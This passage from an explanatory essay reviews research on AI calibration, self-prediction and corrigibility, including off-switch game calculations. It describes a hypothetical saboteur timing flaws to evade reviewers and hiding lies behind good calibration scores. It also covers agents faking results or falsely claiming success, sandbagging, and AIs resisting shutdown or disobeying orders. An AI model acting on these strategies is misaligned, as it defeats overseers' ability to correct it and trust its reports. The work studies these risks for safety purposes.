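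The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from many of the questions, so that the model often lacked the information it needed. Then they tested it on HotpotQA and on six other question sets, covering trivia, maths, science and common sense:

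| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the calibration reward nearly eliminated the expected calibration error but lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. On the other question sets, ordinary training made calibration worse than in the base model, while the calibration reward roughly halved the base model's error, to 0.21. That is still a large error. A model would have it if it always gave 80% confidence and was right 59% of the time.

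When the model was trained on maths problems instead, the new reward reduced calibration error on maths from 0.26 to 0.10. A version first trained on worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty had the best calibration of all, but it lost a lot of accuracy outside maths, possibly because the extra step made it forget other things. Without that step, the calibration reward reduced accuracy only slightly.

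Better calibration can also make a model more capable. Damani and colleagues had a model answer the same question several times and used its stated confidence to help choose among the answers, which improved accuracy.

Later work shows that the gains don't always carry over to new subjects. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) includes a comparison model trained on trivia and search questions with a reward based only on the Brier score. Its calibration error on those kinds of question fell from 42.0% to 15.7%. On school maths problems, the error barely changed, going from 32.2% to 33.3%, although AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.67, which means the model's confidence scores became better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

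Other researchers are extending the method. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains models to reason about a distribution of possible answers, because ordinary reinforcement learning can leave a model putting most of its probability on a single answer. *RL-ARC* (October 2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning. It aims for better calibration "without substantially sacrificing accuracy", which suggests that some loss of accuracy remains a concern.

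### How often current models guess

The company Artificial Analysis uses a benchmark of factual questions on more than 40 topics to test how often models guess. At the benchmark's launch, *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one.

The current version has two main measures, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. This is the grading that Kalai and colleagues propose, with a threshold of 50%. The "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that the model failed to get right, and is the share of those on which it gave a wrong answer:

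hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

The leading models differ widely on this rate. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) added 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second among all models in factual accuracy and on Artificial Analysis' index of general capability, so its guessing is hardly due to a lack of competence.

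For the scaling test, the best comparison is between two models of equal capability. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), from September, gives Argon and GPT-6 Astra the same score on the general index, but hallucination rates of 15% and 51%. (These rates come from an earlier version of the benchmark with some easier questions, so they aren't comparable with the later figures.) The rate can also change quickly between releases. Earlier that month, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with only a modest gain in accuracy. Among Google's models, the more capable Carbon guesses more often than Argon.

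These comparisons suggest that a model's tendency to guess depends heavily on how its developer trains it and doesn't reliably improve with capability. That fits the low correlation Ren and colleagues found between capability and RMS calibration error. However, the hallucination rate doesn't measure calibration. A model that declined every question would score 0%, the best possible rate, and a perfectly calibrated model that answered whenever it was more than half sure would still give some wrong answers.

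Caution also reduces the number of correct answers. Argon gets 48% of questions right, Carbon 58%, and Opus 5.5 about 65%, inferred from its other figures. Net scores, which subtract 1 point for each wrong answer, are 46 for Argon, 54 for Carbon and 48 for Opus 5.5. If each wrong answer lost 9 points instead, the scores would be roughly 29, 16 and −90, putting Argon first. The models might have declined more often if the instructions had warned them of such a penalty, which is why Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the confidence threshold for answering.

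### Calibration in a system with bad goals

The penalty formula applies equally to sabotage. Suppose the billing saboteur gains 1 point for a successful flaw and loses 9 if it gets caught. It should plant a flaw only when its chance of success is above 90%. If it thinks its chance is 95% when it is really 60%, it will go ahead, and after five independent attempts there is a 92% chance that reviewers will have caught at least one flaw. If the developer corrects the saboteur's overconfidence, the saboteur will wait until its chance of success really is above 90%.

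Better calibration could sometimes help the company instead. If the reviewers are so good that sabotage never has a 90% chance of success, a calibrated saboteur will never act, whereas an overconfident one would try and might succeed. However, the company would lose the warning that a failed attempt provides. Better calibration would also show a saboteur that had been overestimating the reviewers opportunities it had been missing. In all these cases the saboteur gets better at pursuing its own goals, and whether that makes it more dangerous depends on the quality of the oversight.

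This argument is about what the system believes, while the training experiments reward what it says. Some of the improvement may come from getting a model to report uncertainty it already had. In Damani and colleagues' ordinary reasoning model, stated confidence on HotpotQA had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. The probability the model assigned to the words of its answer had an AUROC of 0.72, even though that probability was usually much too high. So the model had information about which answers were shaky that its stated confidence didn't convey. If training only teaches a model to report such information, a model intent on sabotage would gain little from it, while its overseers could learn a good deal.

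The overseers benefit only if the system reports its confidence sincerely, and calibration scores are poor at detecting rare insincerity. Suppose the billing saboteur makes 1,000 changes, 990 good and 10 sabotaged, and says it is 99% confident that each one is good. Its calibration error is zero because exactly 99% of the changes are good, even though it lied about all ten flaws. Its Brier score of 0.0099 also looks excellent.

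The intervention test with the calibration reward leaves the main question open. Damani and colleagues changed calibration while keeping accuracy nearly level, but they measured the effect on question sets, where the model had no aim of its own to protect. The proof that a model does best by stating its true confidence assumes that the model cares only about the reward and that the grader knows the right answer. A saboteur has other goals, and overseers may not know the right answer on hard tasks.

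### Knowing when to check

Most AI systems in use are probably not saboteurs, and the case for calibration is much stronger for them. A calibrated agent can prevent accidents like the overloaded power line because it knows when it is unsure and can ask an engineer first. To do this, it needs a good estimate of when it might be wrong and a habit of acting on that estimate, but it doesn't need better motives.

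Calibrated reports also help people decide where to spend limited time. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a reviewer has time to check 200. If the assistant states 90% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but the reviewer has to choose at random and will find about 20 errors. If it instead states 60% for 200 answers and 97.5% for the other 800, and both figures are accurate, the reviewer can check the 200 doubtful answers and find 80 errors.

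That benefit is available today, and developers can increase it without solving alignment by training models to report their confidence and no longer rewarding guesses. But it depends on people trusting the reports enough to leave the other 800 answers unchecked, and a saboteur with a good record would hide its flaws in those answers.

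## Predicting one's own successes and failures

A system could be well calibrated about single answers and still misjudge long tasks. Suppose a billing assistant is moving a company's accounts to a new system in 20 steps and is correctly 97% sure of each one. If the steps succeed or fail independently and the assistant can't recover from a mistake, its chance of finishing the job is only 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. Introspection, which is access to one's own internal states, is a separate ability. A system might notice what it was about to say without knowing whether its code will run. All of these abilities are parts of a self-model.

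### Forecasts made in advance

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) had models answer questions and then estimate the probability that each answer was right. Larger models gave better estimates. The researchers also trained models to estimate whether they knew an answer before proposing one. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of task, but the estimates on those tasks were poorly calibrated.

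Later models haven't improved as steadily as those results might suggest. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models for their chances of solving each of 1,140 short Python problems, then had them try. Every model was overconfident, though most did better than chance at predicting which problems they would solve. Forecasts improved with general capability only in the Claude family, and most Claude models were still worse than several Llama and GPT models at distinguishing the problems they would solve from those they wouldn't. One limitation is that the researchers had to turn off hidden reasoning, because a reasoning model could otherwise solve the problem before giving its forecast.

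They avoided this limitation in another experiment, on 499 longer software tasks. Ten models could each make up to 70 tool calls (actions such as running a command) per task, and gave a new forecast after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although the researchers had expected forecasts to improve as the models learned more about the task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in this experiment, became much less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

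*Beyond Confidence* (2026), which covers 12 models, reports that a model's self-assessments predict its performance better on recall tasks than on tasks that need several steps of reasoning. This makes the self-assessments less useful, because people mostly want forecasts for long tasks.

### How overconfident agents are

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three more recent models on 100 difficult software tasks. One copy of a model wrote the code and another copy estimated the chance that it worked. For every task, the researchers collected one estimate before any work had started, one after an ordinary review of the finished code, and one after a review with instructions to hunt for bugs first:

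| Model | Actual success | Forecast before work | Forecast after ordinary review | Forecast after bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before the work began than after an ordinary review of the finished code, although the differences could be due to chance. A plausible-looking patch may distract the reviewer from how hard the problem was.

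Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence, but it lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimated chance of success almost equally for working and broken code, so the model became more pessimistic without getting better at spotting failures. The other two models' estimates fell more for broken code, but the difference could be due to chance. Doubt during the work was no more informative. Opus 4.5's average forecast of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three-quarters of the way through, which was below its actual success rate. The forecast fell about as much on tasks that went on to succeed as on those that failed.

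The same problem shows up in web research. According to *Last Step Matters* (2026), average confidence halfway through long search tasks was 77%, while the success rate was 31%. Confidence became a good predictor of failure only near the end, after most of the work was done.

Current frontier models still overestimate their own success. *OWE-Bench* (November 2026) had each model read the log of its own attempt at long engineering tasks and forecast its score on test cases it hadn't seen. Every model's average forecast was too high, by between 13 points (Beam 1.0) and 40 points (Gemini 4 Argon). Argon rarely guessed at facts in Artificial Analysis' October figures, so caution about facts evidently doesn't guarantee a realistic view of one's own engineering.

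There is some evidence that stronger models forecast better. *Blind Spots* (2026) compares small models with frontier ones on tasks in a computer terminal. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2, the least overconfident model, overestimated its success rate by 13 points, while Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, overestimated its own by 38. On the harder benchmark, all the models lowered their forecasts, but by less than their success rates fell.

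But a shrinking gap between predicted and actual success rates doesn't have to mean better self-knowledge. Suppose two models forecast a 90% chance of success on every task, and one succeeds 50% of the time and the other 80%. The stronger model is overconfident by 10 points and the weaker one by 40, yet neither model's forecasts distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. A fairer scaling test would also measure how well forecasts separate successes from failures. The Claude models in Barkan and colleagues' first experiment improved on that measure too, which is better evidence than the shrinking gap alone. Kaddour and colleagues saw no clear pattern with scale, but a comparison of three models from three developers can't establish whether one exists.

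### When a forecast changes a decision

Suppose a system gains 1 point if it succeeds at a task, loses 3 if it fails, and gets 0 if it declines. As with answering on a test that deducts 3 points for a wrong answer, it should accept only when its chance of success is above 75%. If it estimates its chance at 90%, it calculates an expected gain of 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 points per task, so it accepts. If it actually succeeds 60% of the time, it loses 0.6 points per task on average, or 60 points over 100 tasks.

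A system that knew only its true average success rate would decline every task and lose nothing. To gain points, it also has to know which tasks it is more likely to succeed at. Suppose it succeeds at 90% of the tasks in one half and 30% in the other, for an average of 60%. If it can recognise the easier half and accepts only those 50 tasks, it gains 30 points.

Barkan and colleagues ran a similar experiment with real coding problems. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, each earning $1 for success and losing $1 for failure, and told it the result of every contract it accepted. They chose the problems so that the model could solve half of them on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet at first accepted too many contracts, but by the fifth it was accepting about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned roughly nothing. The instructions had told both models that failing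 an accepted contract was a sign of overconfidence.

Sonnet already had some ability to tell the problems apart, and that ability didn't improve. It began to profit once it was cautious enough to use it. All the models chose close to rationally given their stated chances of success, so a model with more realistic forecasts should decline more bad contracts. Self-prediction therefore affected the models' conduct in this experiment, but their goal was still profit.

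Asking for help is less clearly a matter of general competence. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) let models either answer a question or pass it to a teammate whose record they had seen, with the aim of maximising the team's score. He then checked whether they tended to hand over the questions they had got wrong in an earlier test, adjusting for visible signs of difficulty such as topic and length. Newer models generally did better, but the correlation between handing over a question and having got it wrong earlier never rose above 0.3. Some models rarely handed over a question even when the teammate had been right every time, and OpenAI's models almost always leaned too far towards answering. Ackerman suspects that later training instilled this habit, in which case better knowledge of their own abilities wouldn't be enough to fix it.

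An agent can also recognise a problem and carry on anyway. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on GPT-5.5 a set of 64 tasks that nobody could properly complete, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 tasks, but it also stopped in the required way, gave the right reason and avoided faking a result in only 26. These tasks test whether an agent can recognise that a job is impossible, which is easier to separate from skill than the ability to forecast its own success.

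The researchers then searched for better instructions and control software to put around the same model. On the tasks used for the search, correct responses rose from 29 to 60 out of 64. On new tasks set in a shop, a similar search left correct responses on impossible tasks at 8 out of 32, and it cut success on feasible tasks from 19 to 9 out of 32 because it rewarded the agent only for stopping. A search that also rewarded finishing feasible tasks avoided that loss, but correct responses on the new impossible tasks rose only to 10 out of 32, which could easily be chance.

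A stronger agent may also be less likely to report failure. *CURA* (2026) compares two agents on 361 tasks that involve operating a computer. The weaker one solved 113 and declared failure 142 times. The stronger one solved 290 and never declared failure, although 64 of its 331 claims of success were wrong. The agents were trained differently, so this comparison can't show that capability caused the difference.

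Training can make a model's account of what it knows more consistent. In one example from *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), a model said it couldn't answer a question, but invented a detailed answer when the same question began by asking whether it knew. After training, it declined to answer both versions. This consistency would make an assistant more reliable, but the example involves no conflict between the assistant's aims and its user's.

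### Knowing one's own tendencies

An operator might also want a model to predict its own conduct, such as whether it would give in to pressure or break a rule. Asking the model takes much less work than testing it in every situation.

Early evidence suggested that models might have special knowledge of themselves. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own responses to hypothetical prompts. These models did better than other models trained to predict the same responses, which the researchers took as a sign of privileged access. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) gives a simpler explanation, which is that models are better at predicting models similar to them, and each model is most similar to itself.

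Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested the idea more broadly. They measured 12 model versions on nine evaluations of behaviours such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and breaking rules, and asked each model to predict how its behaviour would vary across situations. For example, they measured for each school or university subject how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never do so in any subject.

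When models were given only a description of the situation, the correlation between their predicted and actual behaviour averaged 0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. A model's predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched its own behaviour slightly better, at 0.28, and the average of other models' predictions about themselves reached 0.35. The predictions seem to reflect something about how AI assistants behave in general and very little about how they differ from one another. Models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. Frontier models' predictions about themselves were not detectably better, although the data can't rule out a small improvement.

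Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of each model's own behaviour. The models learned to make some narrow predictions, but the training changed how they behaved, so the predictions partly described their behaviour before training. Someone running an intervention test would need to measure conduct again after this kind of training and could not assume that it had improved.

*Tell me about yourself* (Betley, Bao et al., 2025) reports a case in which self-description works better. Models trained to make risky choices could describe themselves as risk-seeking without seeing examples of their own choices. A strong, newly trained tendency may be easier to report than ordinary differences between situations. One commenter on the paper's online summary argued that this kind of self-awareness seems more relevant to alignment than to capabilities. It could help overseers find a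 bad tendency that nobody intended to train, if the model reports it honestly.

### Access to internal states

It is hard to tell from a conversation whether a model is introspecting or repeating what it has read about minds. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) addressed this by changing a model's internal state and checking whether its report changed too. Lindsey recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, for a particular concept and subtracted its average activations for other concepts to get a pattern for that one. He then added the pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

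At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't infer the injection from its own words. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The injections also didn't make it say yes to unrelated questions, which rules out a general tendency to say yes as the explanation.

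Internal states can also affect whether a model accepts an output as its own. Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into a model's answer and asked whether the word was intentional. The model normally answered that it was an accident. But when he had added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activations, it more often answered that the word was intentional, and sometimes gave a made-up reason for it. So the model's answer depended on its internal state, but its explanation could still be false.

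Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, did best overall. Among the other models, success at noticing injected concepts didn't closely follow capability, and base models showed no net ability. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found the ability in openly available models only after later training, especially training on comparisons between better and worse responses. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models can notice that something is off without reliably identifying what it is, and often name a common, concrete concept instead. Noticing that something is off is a much more limited ability than reporting an aim or recognising a flaw in a plan.

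### Knowing one's situation

A self-model also covers situational awareness, which means knowing what one is and what situation one is in, including whether one is being tested. A helpful billing assistant needs to know whether it is connected to live customer accounts or a practice copy, so that it asks before deleting real data. The saboteur could use the same knowledge to behave well in the practice copy and to better judge what it could get away with elsewhere.

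The goal-swap test therefore gives much the same result here as it did for calibration. Barkan and colleagues point out that overconfidence currently limits some of the danger. A system trying to score a chosen amount below its true ability on a test would have to predict which questions it could answer. An overconfident system would miss its target, probably by enough for testers to notice. They also warn that self-prediction could improve quickly, which would remove this protection. Lindsey raises a similar concern about introspection, that a system able to detect a difference between its objectives and its developers' might learn to hide it.

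Situational awareness also makes other safety results harder to trust. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, some frontier models almost never misbehaved on the agent evaluations. Blandfort and Pawar couldn't tell whether this reflected the models' real dispositions or whether the models had recognized that they were being tested.

Self-prediction is a capability by the definition used for calibration and the other properties, because a system can do it well or badly in pursuit of any aim. It has not reliably come with general capability, so developers who want it will probably have to work on it directly. Whether a system tells its operators what it knows about itself depends on its propensities. None of these experiments trained a system to know itself better and then checked what it did when its aims conflicted with its operators' aims.

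## Accepting correction because one may be wrong

A billing assistant that knows its code is often flawed has a reason to accept review. Some researchers hope the same reasoning can extend to an AI system's goals. A system that recognises its developers may have given it the wrong goal might let them change the goal or switch the system off. Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction or shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people correcting it.

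Most goals give a system a reason not to be corrigible. Arbital's *Corrigibility* gives the example of an agent that collects stamps. If its programmers make it collect bottle caps instead, fewer stamps will be collected, so the agent has a reason to stop them, or to let them think they have succeeded. The three theorems in *The shutdown problem* (2024) suggest that this is hard to avoid. Agents that meet some harmless-looking conditions will often try to control whether anyone presses their shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so.

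### An agent that thinks it may be badly designed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wanted an agent that sees itself the way its cautious programmers see it. In Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, this imagined agent thinks "I am incomplete and there is an outside force trying to complete me". It believes that its design may contain errors and that the programmers should fix them. When its calculations strongly favour some drastic action, it suspects the calculations are wrong and asks the programmers before acting. It also doubts its predictions of how the programmers would correct it, so it doesn't make the predicted correction itself and carry on without them.

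That last doubt separates this agent from one that is merely uncertain about its goal. An ordinary uncertain agent takes whichever action does best on average across the possibilities. If it were sufficiently advanced and believed that the answer lay in the programmers' heads, it might take the programmers apart to read it. The agent Yudkowsky had in mind would also doubt its formula for learning from the programmers, so it would want them to stay able to watch and intervene.

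This idea is attractive partly because it might be simple. Human values are complicated, but the principle of letting one's makers fix one's mistakes could be the same for an AI built by aliens. But Arbital recommends it only as a second line of defence, because tests on a weak system may not reveal how the system would apply the principle once it was much more intelligent.

### The off-switch game

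*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a simpler kind of humility, which is uncertainty about what a person wants. A robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is uncertain how much the human would value a particular action. It can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off.

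Here is an example in which the human makes mistakes. The action is worth either +10 or −20 to the human, who misjudges which it is 10% of the time. If the robot gives the good outcome a probability p, then on average its options are worth:

acting = 10p − 20(1 − p)

deferring = 0.9 × 10p − 0.1 × 20(1 − p)

| Probability of the good outcome | Act | Defer | Switch off | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
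| 10% | −17 | −0.9 | 0 | Switch off |
| 60% | −2 | 4.6 | 0 | Defer |
| 98% | 9.4 | 8.78 | 0 | Act |

When the robot is 60% sure its action is good, it defers, because the human will probably stop it if the action is bad. At 98%, the human would wrongly block a good action 9.8% of the time and rightly block a bad one only 1.8% of the time. The robot then does better by acting, even though a bad action loses twice as much as a good one gains. The switch comes at p = 18/19, or about 94.7%. A robot whose confidence rises from 60% to 98% as it learns therefore stops deferring, although the human is as reliable as before.

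If the human never made mistakes, deferring would be worth 10p, which is never less than the value of acting. This is an instance of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' main theorem, that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human and strictly gains if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

The flat 10% error rate is a simplification. In the original paper, the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and allows an action worth U with probability

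1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where a larger β means a more erratic human. Someone who wrongly blocks the +10 action 10% of the time would wrongly allow the −20 action only about 1.2% of the time. But this hardly changes the result, and the robot now stops deferring at about 95.2%. Nearly all of the cost of deferring comes from good actions that the human blocks.

When the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution, with mean μ and variance σ², the paper gives a general formula:

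incentive to defer = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess

Responsiveness is how quickly, on average, the human becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises. Learning reduces σ², which weakens the reason to defer. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

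Designers could keep the robot deferential by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. They also found that exaggerated uncertainty reduces that value more when the robot has more actions to choose from. Deference therefore conflicts with calibration, since a well-calibrated robot that has learned a lot should be confident and so defer less. Sometimes people want less deference, as with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

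### Why the robot's goal matters

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists the three principles behind this approach. The robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain about what they are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. The uncertainty gets most of the attention, but it doesn't make the robot defer to humans without the other two principles.

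Suppose the robot is just as uncertain but has a different goal, such as making paperclips. The action is now worth +10 or −20 paperclips, and the human's decision has nothing to do with paperclips. If the human allows the action with probability q, deferring is worth q times as much as acting. For a robot that is 98% confident, that is 9.4q, which is less than the 9.4 from acting unless the human always says yes. For one that is 60% confident, it is −2q, which is never better than switching itself off. Deferring is not strictly the best option at any level of confidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point about a robot that treats the human as an ordinary part of its environment, like the weather.

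A paperclip-making robot might still ask a human expert on paperclips for information, but it would have no reason to give that person a veto.

Uncertainty about goals therefore fails the goal-swap test. It leads to deference only in a robot that is already aligned. The billing saboteur could be very unsure which flaw would pay best and still have no reason to let the company's reviewer decide.

### When the robot's model is wrong

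When a robot has the right aim, some loss of obedience is an improvement. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that receives a series of orders and infers the human's preferences from them. The paper proves that if the human isn't perfectly rational, a robot that acts on its best estimate of those preferences does better on average than one that follows every order. It can only do better by sometimes disobeying. In the paper's simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed orders only when they were the best option.

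The proof assumes that the robot's model of the human is correct. When the model left out features that the human cared about, the robot was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. If an order makes no sense under its model, the robot treats the order as human error. For example, an assistant with no concept of privacy might take an instruction to leave a customer's file alone as a slip. When the model included irrelevant extra features, the robot was more obedient, and it still did better than one that always obeyed.

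As a safeguard, Milli and colleagues suggested that a robot obey all of its first ten orders and check whether its model can explain them. If it can't, the robot keeps obeying. In simulations, this helped when the model was missing features and did no harm when it wasn't. The researchers included Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist best known for advocating this approach. They concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey but should err towards obedience for now.

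Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, pointed out that the safeguard works only if the rest of the robot works correctly. A robot might represent a better action and a worse one as the same action. Whenever the human orders the better one, the robot's model predicts the order perfectly, so the robot passes the check. It then performs the worse one forever. If the better action was shutting down, the robot will ignore every instruction to shut down.

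Carey's main example is a robot with a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. A robot with the error believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the human orders. The loss of 50 happens 5% of the time, which lowers the average value by 2.5. The human can't make up for this in the other cases, because no outcome is worth more than 2.

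Adding a shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from shutting down. The robot is still uncertain about what the human wants, but it doesn't consider the possibility of a sign error.

If the designers instead hard-code the robot to stop on command, the human can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, a strategy worth 0.9 on average. But if the faulty robot can find a way around the button, it will use it, and the game becomes a losing one again. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't reliably fix this. If the reward is large, even a working robot shuts down instead of doing its job. If the reward exactly offsets what the robot would lose by shutting down, its behavior depends on whether avoiding the button is slightly worse or slightly better for it. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers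 can verify separately, in a robot with no incentive to remove it.

Deference can fail even when the human rarely makes mistakes. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts an example of Russell's in which an assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. Asking first is worth 40.5, because one time in ten Alice would say no and avoid an average loss of 5. Since asking gains only 0.5, Rob does better by booking without asking if Alice's answers are misleading more than about 1.2% of the time.

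At an error rate of 2%, Rob would still expect to gain about 2.8 from booking after hearing Alice say no. Hearing her answer therefore doesn't hurt him, but being bound by it does. The off-switch theorem resembles a standard result that free information never hurts a rational decision-maker. Neth's example shows that this result doesn't by itself support giving someone a veto.

Neth also questions whether AI agents will always want the information. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence that could mislead it. An agent that isn't certain it will update its beliefs correctly can also have reason to turn down free information, and real systems can probably only approximate correct updating.

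One reply is that Rob is right not to defer, since Alice's no is quite likely to be a mistake. Neth accepts this if Rob's prior (what it believed before asking) is reasonable. But the appeal of the off-switch game was that designers wouldn't need to specify human preferences correctly, because the robot would defer anyway. If deference depends on the robot's prior, designers have to get the prior right instead, and Neth sees no reason to think this is easier.

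### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about the human's preferences only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection.

Suppose an AI gives equal probability to two theories of what people ultimately want. It could score 100 points if it knew which was right, but only 50 by compromising between them. If it shuts down, people will pursue what they want and score 60. Shutting down beats compromising, even though people are less capable than the AI. But the AI could also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows which theory is right, and then score 100. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

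This would be fairly harmless if the AI ended up with the right theory, but it might see all the evidence and still settle on something people don't want. In an example from *Corrigibility*, an AI tries to make people happy but considers only two theories, that opiates make people happiest and that stimulants do. When people resist the opiates, the AI learns from this and gives them stimulants. It also resists when its programmers try to turn it off, because neither theory allows for people not wanting to be drugged.

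If an AI can learn nothing about its goal from human behaviour, it has no reason to defer to humans and will pursue the average of its possible goals. Designers therefore can't secure deference just by making the AI's uncertainty impossible to resolve. In Arbital's analysis, the AI would defer only if it expected its reasoning about its goal to go wrong even after taking that expectation into account. It isn't clear how to write down such a belief.

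Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes a short debate between Russell and Yudkowsky about this. An assistance game is a model in which an AI helps a person whose preferences it has to learn, and CHAI is Russell's research centre. Russell argued that continuing to observe people is itself an action, so the off-switch game applies to it too. If people might object, such as when the AI is using scarce resources, it has a reason to ask, and if observing is guaranteed to be harmless, he saw no problem. Yudkowsky answered that the AI will stop observing once it expects no more useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain, and that it will protect itself now because it expects to reach that point.

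Russell also said that the AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. He added that if the AI's goal were only slightly wrong, so that people got 99.9% of the possible benefit, they would probably still be far better off than they would be through their own efforts. Yudkowsky replied that every learning rule anyone knows how to state would settle on a goal far from human values. He said that even a perfect rule wouldn't produce an AI that allowed shutdown, though nobody would need to shut that AI down.

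Yudkowsky seems to be right about shutdown. Uncertainty makes an AI open to correction only about the possibilities it considers, and Carey's sign error shows that this openness can fail even in a very simple system. Russell's case is stronger for teaching an AI human values. He compared the approach to writing an algorithm for square roots instead of guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number, and Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning values is probably much simpler than the values themselves. The approach could also be useful for early systems, which still have a lot to learn from people. But if the learning rule itself is wrong, the AI's uncertainty gives it no reason to let anyone fix the rule.

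### Yielding even when confident

The robot that is 98% sure correctly estimates that it has a 2% chance of being wrong, and it acts because that chance is small. By contrast, a corrigible agent in Arbital's sense lets its programmers correct it even when the correction looks like a mistake.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2026) builds this disposition directly into an assistant. The assistant has five objectives in strict order of priority: waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible changes and, last, doing its task. The first objective gives +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval, and its weight is so large that no gain on the task can make up for the difference. In the earlier example, the 98% confident robot loses 0.62 points on average by waiting. Nayebi's assistant would wait anyway, even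 if it were 100% confident.

This design does much better than uncertainty on the goal-swap test. If we replace the assistant's task with sabotage, the first four objectives remain, so the assistant still proposes each action truthfully and waits for an answer.

Nayebi proves that the assistant defers even to people who make mistakes, and when the assistant and the human know different things. In an ordinary off-switch game, differences in knowledge can undermine deference. As Nayebi notes, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less.

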